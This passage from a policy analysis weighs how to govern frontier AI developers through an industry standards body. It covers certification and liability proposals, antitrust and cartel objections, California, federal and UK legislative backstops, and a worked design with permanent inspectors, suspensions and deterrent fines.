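RAND's ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but they fit the historical record. Industry certification closely resembles Responsible Care after 2005, whose outside audits had no discernible effect on emissions. The one advantage Mitch and colleagues saw in certification is that companies may follow rules more sincerely if they helped write them. INPO's record supports this, although its members also had a regulator to fear. Mitch and colleagues thought government-led regimes might be warranted if one expects AI to threaten catastrophe.

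The planned Standards Authority would begin somewhere between RAND's two weakest models. A purely voluntary body of this kind could still do useful work quickly, such as agreeing on test methods, warning members about security flaws and collecting incident reports, because these tasks require little power over anyone. It would probably fail when a rule cost one member a large share of its sales.

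Ball's proposal gives companies a better reason to join. Several private bodies would compete to certify developers, and certification would protect a developer from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused its models. The government would authorize the bodies and could withdraw authorization from any that were lax. Competition might produce better and cheaper methods than a single regulator would. It could also lead companies to look for the most lenient certifier, so the proposal includes safeguards against this.

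Protection from lawsuits also creates moral hazard, so the certifier's standards would have to achieve more than the lawsuits would have. The protection Ball proposed does not seem to cover the break-ins of 2026, because no customer had misused the models. Developers would therefore still have a legal reason to prevent accidents they cause themselves. Ball made the proposal in 2025 and has since joined OpenAI, according to the contributors' notes in Ziosi.

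### Three objections

#### A cartel

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the leading companies' plans "a cartel by any other name" in *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* He compared them to credit rating agencies. In 1975 the SEC recognized three agencies without publishing criteria for others to qualify, and 25 years later there were still only three. The agencies took payment from the companies whose bonds they rated, and later gave top ratings to risky mortgage securities. He also cited European carmakers, who won an exemption from competition law in 1985 after arguing that safety required them to control who sold and serviced their cars.

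Gomez agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. Cohere competes with the likely founders, so it has a commercial interest in the argument, but the warning about rating agencies is sound. It also applies to government-backed bodies, since the SEC created the barrier. An AI standards body could reduce this danger by publishing its entry criteria, giving outsiders most of the seats on its board and exempting companies whose models are far from the frontier.

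#### Antitrust law

AI users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, alleging that their public agreement to "pace the frontier" illegally restrains competition, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. The companies have asked for an antitrust exemption, which Hanley and Rao (2026) called "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

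*AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reports the views of a group of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption, but many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies, such as letters on whether the Justice Department would challenge a particular plan. One expert cited a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. That precedent could be a problem for companies that agree among themselves to delay products.

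Miller argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing antitrust law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Shared test methods and incident reports are much easier to defend than an agreement on how fast to develop AI. Ball suggested passing sensitive safety information through a government or private intermediary, so that competitors don't exchange it directly. The safest arrangement would be for the standards body to measure models and for a government agency to set any limits on the speed of development.

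#### Delaying a law

A voluntary body might persuade legislators that they no longer need to act, even if its rules are weak. But its standards could also become the basis for legally binding ones, as NERC's did. To show that they aren't trying to avoid regulation, the founders of an AI body could support a law that makes membership compulsory. They could also write an expiry date into the body's charter, so that it would close after, say, two years unless a government had begun to supervise it.

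### Possible backstops

SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, and state agencies can check what they disclose. Ziosi reports that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and that California still needs better ways to evaluate models and more complete information about serious incidents. The law can therefore give a standards body evidence, but does less to help it stop a company that resists.

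The recommendations Newsom released on 18 November 2026 would fill this gap by letting California order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January. California could be an effective backstop even if Congress did nothing, because several of the leading companies have their headquarters there.

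The three federal proposals that Hashim and colleagues compared differ in strength. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. That act is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so California could go further.

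The UK committee identified ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to demand access to models, verify companies' safety claims or halt a deployment. Britain's AI Security Institute has plenty of expertise, but companies cooperate with it voluntarily. New powers would let Britain protect its own market and test models independently, but not stop a training run in California. The committee acknowledged that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, and it has asked for evidence on how Britain could use its G20 presidency in 2027 to secure an international convention.

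### A worked design

A design that follows the historical record would combine INPO's close inspection with NERC's legal position. Congress would make membership mandatory for every company that trains or sells models in the United States above a certain capability threshold. A federal regulator would set the threshold so that the body's founding members couldn't use it to exclude competitors or exempt themselves. Developers of open-weight models would need clearance before publishing the weights, because nobody can recall published weights.

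The body would employ permanent inspectors at each company and pay them from a compulsory levy, so a company couldn't dismiss strict inspectors or withhold their pay. Inspectors would have access to unreleased models and run the body's own tests on them. They would report to the company's directors and the regulator at the same time, which would avoid the long private correspondence that preceded Peach Bottom's shutdown. Most of the body's board members would come from outside the industry.

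The body would penalize a company for crossing a capability limit without approved safeguards, hiding a serious incident or reporting it late, or failing to fix a known fault by the deadline. A company that promptly reported an honest mistake would have to correct it but would not pay a fine. If inspectors found that a model had crossed a limit, the company would have to suspend the model's training and use that day, including internal use. The fine would depend on what the company had gained. Permanent inspectors might raise the chance of detection from 25% to 80%, which would reduce the fine needed to deter the company in the earlier example from $2.3bn to about $720m.

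The regulator could lift a suspension it thought unjustified, order one the body had refused to impose, or write a rule itself if the industry's experts delayed. FERC lacks this last power over the grid. The company could appeal to the regulator, which would have to decide within 14 days, and then to a court. The suspension would stay in force during the appeals because a dangerous model could do irreversible harm in that time. The short deadline would limit the harm from a mistaken suspension.

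Until Congress passed such a law, companies could create part of this system by contract. Each might deposit $1bn with an independent trustee and lose some of it if arbitrators found a violation. The trustee would keep the deposit for two years after a company left, so that members couldn't escape a penalty by resigning. The founders should ask the antitrust agencies to review the contract first. The contract would bind only the companies that signed it.
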